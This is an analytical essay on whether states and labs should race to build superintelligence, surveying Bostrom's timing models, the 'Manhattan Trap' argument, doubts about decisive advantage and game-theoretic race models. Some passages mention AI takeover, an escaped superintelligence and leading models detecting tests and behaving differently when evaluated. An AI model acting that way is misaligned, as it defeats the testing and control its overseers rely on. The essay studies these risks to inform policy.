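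In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, is one of the existing people whose lives Bostrom weighs. Bostrom says his analysis leaves out important considerations and does not by itself imply any policy.

Bostrom's argument also supports racing much less than it seems to, because it favours building superintelligence soon, whoever builds it. If a Chinese superintelligence cured ageing and China shared the treatment, an American patient would live just as long as if an American one had found the cure, so enmity would be zero on this measure. Enmity would be high only if the winner kept the treatment from everyone else. If that left the patient with 40 years of life instead of 1,400, enmity would be 97%.

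### What waiting buys

The 97% limit compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model allows a delay, during which safety work reduces the risk but people go on dying of other causes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for a range of cases, including these:

| How much safety work cuts the risk each year | Best delay if the risk is now 20% | Best delay if the risk is now 50% |
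|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | None | None |
| 10% of its level | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% of its level | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

Even in a model that counts only existing people and assumes immense benefits for them, years of delay are often best. An immediate launch is best when safety work achieves almost nothing. Such results can be fragile. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma*, which added the option of a pause to Jones's model, had a coding error in its table of the best pauses. With the corrected code, released in August 2025, a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

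The basic argument for waiting is that a government can end a delay whenever it likes, but nobody can recall a superintelligence that has escaped. Jones cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology when its harms are partly irreversible. Waiting is especially useful if it produces information. In another of Bostrom's models, developers test a finished system repeatedly, launch early if it keeps passing and go back to work if it keeps failing. He adds that testing helps only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

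A race makes that much harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that much of safety research consists of measuring danger, which is of little use if no one can stop when a system turns out to be dangerous. Racing also leaves less time to learn, since doubling the pace of development halves the time researchers have to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Laws, treaties and safeguards against misuse also take time, and better AI speeds them up only a little.

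Waiting has limits too. Rendall and colleagues note that leading models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result, so a year of tests could leave developers more confident than they should be. Bostrom largely accepts the advocates' point that safety research needs capable systems, and expects a burst of progress once researchers can study the finished AI. In many of his cases, the best plan is to develop it quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. But that pause would come when a rival has the most to gain from overtaking.

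How much of a threat from a rival does it take to make waiting a mistake? Say a developer's AI is equally likely to carry a 2% or a 38% risk of catastrophe, which averages 20%. A year of work would reveal which it is and, in the bad case, bring the risk down to 10%. Waiting would therefore cut the average to 6%. During that year, however, a rival might finish first with an AI that carries a 20% risk. If the developer would certainly win by going ahead now, waiting is better as long as the chance of the rival finishing first is below

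(r − r′) / [(1 − r′) − (1 − q)(1 − e)]

where r is the developer's risk now (20%), r′ its risk after waiting (6%) and q the rival's risk. For an enmity of 0.1, the limit is 64%. It falls to 26% for an enmity of 0.5, and to 15% for an enmity of 1.

A rival's progress cancels the benefit of waiting when the delay is long compared with the lead, and a shorter delay is enough to do this if an actor dreads the rival's victory. A country that is two years ahead can usually justify a one-year delay to work on safety, even if it thinks defeat would be terrible, but it probably can't if it is only two months ahead. Bostrom also warns that a pause could push development into secret programmes or towards less scrupulous developers, which would raise both the chance that a rival finishes first and the risk if it does.

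Rendall and colleagues want countries to make rivals' AI safer by sharing what they learn about controlling it, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the example above, if sharing reduced the rival's risk from 20% to 5%, an actor with an enmity of 0.1 should wait even if the rival was certain to finish first. An actor with an enmity of 1 would gain nothing from sharing, since it considers a safe defeat no better than a catastrophe.

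### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman criticise the race to superintelligence on its own assumptions. They accept that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then ask what a rival that believed this would do while the leading state was still building it.

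If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, a well-informed Chinese government would see the project as a threat to its existence and would have to act before the United States finished. Katzke and Futerman think it might launch a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, gambling that America would not respond with nuclear weapons. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

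They see only three ways for America to avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and America would have no need to. America might keep its progress secret, but even the Manhattan Project leaked, and the data centres and power supplies for a superintelligence would be hard to hide. Or China might believe it had a good chance of winning, but that would require a close race, in which America would have no time to spare for safety. Spying creates a similar problem, because if China can steal the technology, America gains no lasting lead, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

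This reasoning has gaps. A government might race precisely because its rival has not yet understood the stakes but soon will, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner expected of China in 2024. That scenario has become less plausible since Donald Trump began announcing that whoever wins AI wins. The third condition is also easier to meet than Katzke and Futerman suggest, because China only has to *believe* that it can win, and governments often overestimate their chances. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so both sides could think they were ahead.

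Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a preventive war is likely, although they consider it one of the three great dangers of a race. They write that many policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. A visible explosion in AI capabilities might change that. A race could also cause an unplanned war by putting automated weapons into service sooner and leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI could help a country find its enemy's missiles and submarines. Even a false belief that it had done so could make the enemy quicker to fire.

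Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI improving too fast for rivals to match would probably also improve too fast for its makers to control. Methods that controlled one version might fail on a far more capable one, leaving very little time to develop new ones. The race would also draw money and researchers away from work on control.

This is the most persuasive step in the argument, because the same speed that makes the lead decisive also makes the AI hard to control. But it shows only that the risk is higher than it would be with slower progress. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so it does not follow when they conclude that their assumptions make it highly probable. Someone who put the risk at 1% might raise that to 5% and still continue development. Advocates would add that a leader with a large enough margin could slow down at the dangerous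 stage, as Aschenbrenner proposes.

An AI that could overpower China could also overpower Congress, the courts and the rest of the American army, which would make a coup much easier for the few people in charge of it. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China, provided America remained a liberal democracy. A race makes that less likely, because it requires speed and secrecy, while designing an AI that refuses illegal orders takes time and public debate.

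Advocates can reply that slow or international development would also leave someone in control of a superintelligence. That is true, but it would allow more time to build in safeguards. A more awkward problem is that the states in Katzke and Futerman's argument care about survival, and a state can survive the end of its democracy. Citizens have every reason to see a coup as a harm, but the officials who would carry it out might see it as a benefit, and they would be among those deciding whether to race.

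Together, these dangers can reverse a decision to build. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States builds because a 10% risk is lower than a 20% one, but the example leaves out war and dictatorship. If each added an independent 10% risk of an equally bad outcome, the total risk of building would be 27% (1 − 0.9³). That is higher than 20%, so the United States should hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add two dangers to hostile takeover by AI, misuse and preventive war. Rapid disruption could make one social system after another collapse, and competition could lead people to gradually hand over power to obedient AIs. Controlling the first superintelligence would remove only the danger of hostile takeover. If each of the five dangers had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 23%, and solving the control problem would lower it only to 19%.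 They concede that some of the dangers may offset each other. For instance, an AI that reliably obeys its owner is less likely to take over but more useful to a tyrant.

### Why a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a well-informed state would rather nobody built a superintelligence than build one alone. It would race only if it expected its rival to, which makes the situation a trust dilemma. They also argue that mutual restraint does not need perfect inspections, because the dangers of racing leave little reason to cheat. With the payoffs in the earlier table (10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for holding back alone), a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above about 11%. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be above 50%.

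The conclusion therefore depends on how bad it is to race alone, but much of the harm that critics describe comes from two sides racing each other. This makes the argument less secure than it looks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which joint restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, a joint race 2 and holding back alone 0. After setting out the harms of racing, they lower the value of a joint race from 2 to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone is still better than joint restraint (4 versus 3) and a joint race is still better than holding back alone (1 versus 0). Both sides now have more to gain from an agreement, but each would still do better by breaking it.

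A lone racer would face less time pressure than one with a competitor close behind, but it could still lose control of its AI, provoke an attack or fall to a coup. These dangers may outweigh the prize for some countries but not others. In some cases that Roussel and colleagues study, restraint is in the leader's interest while the laggard still prefers to race.

Advocates of racing can still argue that the rival will race regardless, so most of the dangers exist whatever one does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it were certain of this, but reply that no state is certain to race. Rendall and colleagues add that a country that provokes a race can also lose it. An American government that believed a Chinese victory would be irreversible should be especially reluctant to start a race that China might not otherwise have entered.

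## The case for doubting the belief itself

Advocates and critics of racing often both assume that whoever first builds a very powerful AI could dominate everyone else, but a third group doubts this. If the doubters are right, a government that takes risks to gain such power and one that holds back because such power is so dangerous may both be relying on a mistake.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Chinese AI projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies", for instance with AI-controlled drones. Bauschard asks in response what China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a better model would become military power. One country can be ahead in cyberattack while another is ahead in robotics or manufacturing. Topping the model rankings for a month would not give China a serious advantage, but being able to break into American weapons systems would, if the United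 States could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them.

### What a lead would have to do

A lead in AI models brings domination only if it lasts, resists copying and theft, turns into economic or military power, and survives the rival's countermeasures.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that advocates of racing imagine a threshold of capability at which an AI can overpower any AI one step behind. There may be no such threshold. If AI systems came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A wide gap is hard to open if each advance takes more computing power and data than the one before, because followers then need less of both for their next advance than the leader does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better algorithms could change this. If each generation of AI found more efficient ways to train the next, and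 those gains did not shrink, the leader could pull far ahead.

Followers can also copy the leader by training their own models on its outputs or by stealing its model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of security on which only the top level keeps out a determined, well-funded state. In 2025 they put AI companies at level two or three, and thought a few months of quick fixes very unlikely to raise them to level four or five. A thief would still need people who could improve the stolen model and enough chips to run it, so America's lead in computing power might still give it an advantage after a theft.

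Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) focus on the third condition, turning a lead into power, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make a monopoly hard to keep. Narayanan and Kapoor had already grouped AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe similarly concluded from the history of such technologies that AI was unlikely to bring military dominance quickly.

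These bottlenecks may protect a loser less than they seem to. The rules that slow drug trials don't bind an army, and a government that feared defeat would set aside many other rules. It would have more trouble speeding up mines, factories and power stations, and Bauschard notes that drones need all three.

Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research in mid-2026, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor's team plans to repeat the test with better models. This first result is weak evidence about what AI will be able to do in even a year or two.

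The final condition concerns the rival's response. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI is very unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. The attacker would have to disable almost all of its enemy's weapons on the first attempt, in an operation it could never fully rehearse. The defender could build decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance, as traffickers do with drugs. None of this requires advanced AI. Fearon is more worried that AI will help terrorists make biological and chemical weapons, a danger that winning the race would not remove.

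### How a short lead could still be enough

Advocates can reply that a short lead would matter far more if technological progress sped up. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of Forethought, who expect a century of technological progress in a decade if nobody agrees to slow down. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would represent as much progress as the lead that Aschenbrenner thinks decided the Gulf War. Daniel Kokotajlo argues similarly in the AI Impacts essay on soft takeoff, a rise in AI capability that takes years instead of days. He argues that a decisive lead doesn't require a sudden jump, because a great deal of progress can fit into the gap between leader and follower. This assumes that the gap stays about as long in calendar time as before, but theft and copying would shorten it.

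Forethought's scenario, in which one country outgrows the rest of the world, avoids Fearon's objection because the leader attacks nobody, but it might take a long time. If two economies started out equal and one grew by 30% a year while the other grew by 3%, the leader would need about 20 years to reach 99% of their combined output. Accelerating growth would shorten this, though the rival would probably still have years to copy the leader. The loser would also keep its nuclear weapons, and Fearon thinks that even a huge economic advantage would not make invading the loser safe. A country with 1% of world output would have little say over the world's future, but it could still govern itself. This is a milder defeat than conquest, so enmity (e) should be lower.

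Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because nobody can yet conceive of what it would do. They point out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. Fearon answers that if a superintelligence might do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to try to destroy all work on it at once. Racing would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. His list of countermeasures is persuasive for AI that only improves on existing weapons, but any such list becomes less reassuring the further AI goes beyond human ability.

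One objection is that AI might improve itself so fast that the leader's advantage becomes enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an actor has a decisive advantage only while it controls its AI, and that rapid self-improvement makes losing control more likely. This is a good reason to expect less from winning, but it isn't reassuring, because it replaces some of the chance of a decisive victory with a chance of catastrophe.

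### What doubt does to the break-even risk

Let d be the probability that the winner's advantage would be decisive. If a rival's victory would carry an enmity of e₁ with a decisive advantage and e₀ without one, overall enmity is

e = d × e₁ + (1 − d) × e₀

This assumes that the drop from a safe win to catastrophe is the same in both cases. Suppose an actor has an e₁ of 0.8 and an e₀ of 0.1 (the figure used earlier for an ordinary technology race), and its rival is certain to build, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. If the actor is sure the advantage would be decisive, its break-even risk is 84%. If it puts the chance of that at 50%, its enmity falls to 0.45 and its break-even risk to 56%.

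Doubt also has a second effect. A winner without a decisive advantage can't stop the loser from building an AI later, so going ahead no longer removes the danger of a careless rival. With r as the actor's own risk and q as the rival's, the condition for going ahead becomes

r ≤ 1 − (1 − q)(1 − e) / [1 − (1 − d)q]

| Probability that the advantage would be decisive (d) | Break-even risk, counting only the smaller loss from defeat | Break-even risk if a defeated rival may also build later |
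|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84% | 84% |
| 50% | 56% | 51% |
| 25% | 42% | 32% |
| 10% | 34% | 19% |
| 0% | 28% | 10% |

Doubt greatly lowers the acceptable risk, but even a small chance of a decisive advantage matters. If the chance is 10%, the break-even risk in the last column is nearly twice what it would be if the chance were zero. Policy should therefore weigh the belief in proportion to its probability rather than ignore it because it is uncertain.

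Nobody has a good estimate of that probability. If each of the four conditions has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 24%. If each has a 90% chance, the combined chance is 66% and the break-even risk is 62%. If each has a 50% chance, the combined chance is 6% and the break-even risk is 16%. It is hard to see what evidence could currently settle which of these last two cases is closer to the truth.

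The case for caution also depends on why someone doubts that the advantage would be decisive. A person who thinks AI will change the world slowly should usually also expect less danger from losing control of it, so both the acceptable risk and the actual risk fall. But someone who expects very powerful AI, and doubts only that its owner could keep it from rivals, faces the same danger as before for a smaller gain. This second doubt is the stronger reason for caution. It would also make an agreement easier to keep, since a country that cheated would gain little more than a few months.

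Because of these doubts, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who had already lowered the value of a joint race, also cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as joint restraint. Racing is then no longer always the better choice, and if both countries hold back, neither has a reason to change course. But this result requires the two values to be equal. A government with slightly more confidence in decisive advantage would value racing alone at a little over 3, which would put it back in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters, and here a very small difference changes the order.

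### When the belief creates the race

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Sarah Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, whether or not they are right. Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period when countries can't tell how far their rivals have got. She suggests that faster and more open development might be safer because it would end the uncertainty sooner, although a race gives countries strong reasons to hide their progress.

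Talking about an AI race might also bring one about. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) consider the dangers of both race talk and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. They also acknowledge that the talk reflected real changes, such as China's announcement that it aimed for global leadership in AI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's later work is blunter. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". There is a race, as the title of another of his articles makes plain, but American companies are the ones running it: *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual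 work as well as people can.)

The fear is that American officials will declare that the winner will dominate the world, and then start racing. Chinese officials would decide that they can't risk losing and speed up too, which would seem to prove the Americans right. Under the earlier formula, if this talk doubled each side's chance of building, it would also double the risk of catastrophe that the other side would accept, even if no lead could ever be decisive.

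There is fairly good evidence that such talk has influenced American policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) describes how the idea of an imminent, sudden and decisive AGI spread through policy circles during the Biden administration, which tried to slow China by restricting its access to advanced chips. Companies also found the idea useful. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. The article draws on research that its writer did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it doesn't independently confirm his view, and the idea could still be true even though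 companies benefit from it.

Public evidence also suggests that China has been pursuing something other than AGI. Transformer reports that the country's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that in its latest five-year plan the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top planning body has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. The heads of several Chinese companies do say that they want to build AGI, but they spend far less on it than their American competitors.

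There is much less evidence that American talk has changed what China does. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This suggests how the talk could do harm, but a single remark doesn't show that any Chinese policy changed.

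There is also some tension between Ó hÉigeartaigh's two claims. Americans have been talking about an AI race with China since 2017, so if China still isn't racing, the talk has been slow to become self-fulfilling. Perhaps Chinese leaders pay more attention to what Washington does than to what Americans say. Rendall and colleagues observe that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which is odd if it thinks coming second means subjugation. Even if China speeds up, it will be hard to tell whether the talk, the chip controls or the rapid progress of American AI was responsible.

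So the last step in the argument, that American talk of decisive advantage leads China to race, is still a conjecture. A government could act on it without giving up much, because it can fund research and protect its models without announcing that the winner will rule the world. It would mainly lose a very effective argument for the funding.

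## What a larger prize does to safety in a race

Anyone who believes in decisive strategic advantage has more reason to want to win, whether or not the belief is true. If all the competitors believe it, each may cut safety to get ahead, and together they can take more risk than any of them wanted. Economists and political scientists have built models to work out how much more. In the best-known model, Armstrong and colleagues introduced enmity (e).

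### Trading safety for speed

In this model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe. As in the break-even calculation, a team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a catastrophe at 0.

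The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that skimping on safety seldom changes who wins. When μ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal in capability, so the least careful one wins.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. That is less strange than it sounds, because a laboratory can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same safety level, s. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, two things happen:

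- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the two outcomes differ by e and either one requires the winner's AI to be safe. The gain is therefore ε × se/μ.
- If it was going to win anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The cost is therefore ε/n.

Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

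Safety cannot exceed 1, so the teams take no risk at all if μ is at least en.

With two teams and μ = 1, a larger prize doesn't raise the probability of catastrophe until enmity exceeds 0.5. The probability then climbs from zero to 33% at an enmity of 0.75 and 50% at an enmity of 1. Both teams cut safety equally, so each still wins half the time. At an enmity of 1, the race is worth 0.25 to each team, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety.

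This risk depends on what the teams believe. If a rival's victory would really be only half as bad as a catastrophe, but both teams think it would be just as bad, their mistake alone creates a 50% chance of catastrophe. Even teams with an enmity of 1 stop well short of the 100% risk they would accept if their rival were otherwise certain to win, because each might win without cutting any more corners and so has something to lose.

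Competitors could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds an agreement to the model under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. Suppose two firms with an enmity of 0.8 each promise to give away half their profits if they win, and each values a donated dollar at 60 cents. Because the loser values the winner's donations, enmity falls to 0.5 and the probability of catastrophe drops from 38% to zero. But Bova and colleagues note that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage would have that power, so the promise is least credible when the prize is largest.

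### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

The teams may know more than this. If each knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', its safety level is

s = x/(en − e + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ (delta). To overtake a leader with a safety level of s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so this is how careful the leader can afford to be.

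The table gives the probability of catastrophe for two teams with μ = 1.

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Teams are safest when none of them knows how capable it is, because each then has a fair chance of winning and so has something to lose. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by neglecting safety, since it would rarely have won anyway. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found that players who fell behind took more risk. Strong teams don't make up for this by being more careful. When teams know only their own capability and enmity is 1, the most capable team possible chooses a safety level of 0.5, the level every team chose when none knew its capability, and all the others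 choose less.

When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. Two teams with μ = 1 differ in capability by a third of a unit on average, so at an enmity of 1 the leader's average safety is a third. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can be completely safe if it is at least half a unit ahead, as it is in a quarter of races. This is why public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge in the last column.

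Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. The result would be awkward for anyone who wants AI companies to be more open, but it relies on the strong assumption that the team with the highest score always wins.

### Luck, and two meanings of "decisive"

Research involves luck, and the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for this with two states whose scores, k₁ and k₂, affect the odds but don't settle the result. The first state wins with probability

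exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

where m measures how decisive the race is. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the Armstrong model.

A race can offer a decisive advantage without being a decisive race, which is one where a small lead reliably wins. In a lottery for control of the world, for example, the winner would gain a decisive advantage, but nobody would gain by cutting corners because doing so would not improve their odds. Likewise, when m is close to 0 in the model, states choose complete safety even if enmity is high.

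Even when the prize is small, a small lead may be enough to win, which can make a race more dangerous. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models equally capable players who choose how tightly to restrict a technology, knowing that it will destroy them all if anyone passes some unknown threshold. Suppose the gain from winning is only a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe, which makes enmity about 0.09. With two players, the equilibrium chance of catastrophe is 7% if a technology 5% more powerful than its rival wins 54% of the time, and 42% if it wins 81% of the time. Believing that a few months' lead will decide the race may therefore do more harm than believing that the winner will rule the world. People who expect very rapid self-improvement tend to believe both.

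Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the curse of information also depends on how decisive the race is. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9 and μ is 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness, m, is above 6. Below that, learning that the other side is far away in capability reduces risk more than learning that it is close increases it. Even in the most decisive race possible, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% for both kinds of knowledge at these values of enmity and μ, so making knowledge public adds little risk there. Part of the original result still holds, in that states that don't know even their own capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

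Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with history. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American intelligence did not know the real number and feared that it was in the hundreds, so the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. If the wide gap had been public knowledge, the United States might not have rushed. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed publicly that the race was close, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa built its nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals.

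These examples show that information affects how hard states compete, but they are little help in judging the risk of catastrophe. A failed satellite launch endangers hardly anyone beyond the launch site, and the risk in the missile race came mainly from having the missiles, not from rushed engineering. Each combination of secrecy and closeness also has only about one example, so many other differences between the cases could explain the results.

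The case for secrecy weakens further when competitors can respond to one another over time. In the models above, each side chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time, so a firm can slow down while watching whether its rival does the same. If new capabilities stay hidden inside a firm for a while before release, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes joint restraint harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which examines both trust and transparency, finds that every equilibrium ends in disaster when firms strongly suspect their rival will never stop.

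The results about information therefore conflict less than they seem to. Publishing everyone's position can make a race without an agreement more dangerous if the race is close and small leads decide it. But an agreement to slow down requires that information, and the earlier comparison of a joint delay with a race showed that a workable agreement greatly reduces the acceptable risk. Keeping positions secret adds only modest safety, which is not worth losing the chance of an agreement.

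### Sharing the hazard while competing for the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks why companies would race so fast towards something that might destroy them. He models three American labs passing through a takeoff period between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms top human experts. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Faster research brings more capable AI sooner but leaves less time to learn how to control it, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys all three.

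The key quantity is the "value of a month", Gan's term for how much danger one more month of delay would remove. A delay lets safety knowledge grow, but it also leaves the world exposed to the current systems for longer. When the labs race, the first effect is much larger, and a month's delay raises the chance of survival by about 8.3% in relative terms, from 25% to about 27%.

If one rule slowed every lab equally, the only cost of waiting a month would be getting the profits a month later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, this costs 0.25%, so the labs should jointly keep waiting until the return from another month falls to 0.25%. A single lab in a race needs a much higher return, for two reasons. It takes account of only a third of the danger, because the other two labs share the harm from its speed, so the return has to be three times as high, at 0.75%. It would also lose ground in the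 contest for commercial leadership, which adds another 7.5 percentage points. A racing lab therefore stops waiting once the return from another month falls below about 8.3%, which is 33 times the threshold the labs would choose jointly.

The table compares the race with versions that remove one or both of these pressures.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
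|---|---|---|---|
| Race between three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | not given | 33% |
| One rule for every lab | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with a delay of 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The contest's share of the gap between 75% and 6% depends on which of the two pressures is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Making each lab count all the danger first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39%. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the pressures multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger reacts three times as strongly to any private gain from speed, including the prize.

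The 18-month race at 50% of computing power is an assumption, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the model reproduces it. The result therefore isn't independent evidence that real labs race too fast. The 75% risk comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is far above the 5–10% median in surveys of AI researchers, though those surveys don't ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff. If the full-speed risk is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 4%. In that case, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, and removing it second closes 20%, for an average of 44%. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, impatience and the neglect of shared danger are enough to explain the assumed race without a contest.

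The takeoff period must also last more than about 13 months for the assumed race to be an equilibrium. If it is shorter, each month of exposure is so dangerous that a lab would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to go as fast as it can. Doubling the period to 36 months changes little. The common rule would then cut the risk from 75% to 4%, and the contest's average share would be 69%.

Under its other assumptions, the model shows how strongly a race can respond to the prize. In the baseline, the prize for commercial leadership makes up half of what the surviving industry is worth. If it made up a quarter, the labs would spend only 8% of their computing power on capability research and the risk would be 49%. If it made up three-quarters, they would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk would be 81%. As in the Armstrong model, the effect of a larger prize is uneven. Here,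 most of the loss of safety happens as the prize grows from small to medium, and larger prizes reduce safety little further because little remains.

The common rule looks less practical than its 6% risk suggests. It would nearly halt capability research, and it reaches the goal in under six years partly because computing power keeps doubling every six months. Gan leaves out foreign competitors, who would have those years to catch up. The 12-month version is easier to imagine, but it leaves a 47% risk. However, the labs in the model care only about losing their own businesses, so a rule that counted everyone else's lives would slow them down even more.

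One lab's restraint lowers the risk, but much less than a common rule would. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. The other two slow down because speed improves their odds less with one competitor out of the way. Their slowdown contradicts the common claim that a rival will take advantage of any restraint.

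### Whether more competitors make it worse

The simplest prediction is that more teams make a race more dangerous. In the Armstrong model with no information, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80%. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless. Gan finds a similar pattern, with a risk of 53% for two labs, 75% for three and 81% for four or five.

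Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Past a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each would expect reaching human-level AI to do it more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether it took part or not, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is the argument that others will build it anyway, and each firm that acts on it gives the others the same reason to continue. This reasoning could explain why some company leaders warn that AI might kill everyone while spending billions to build it.

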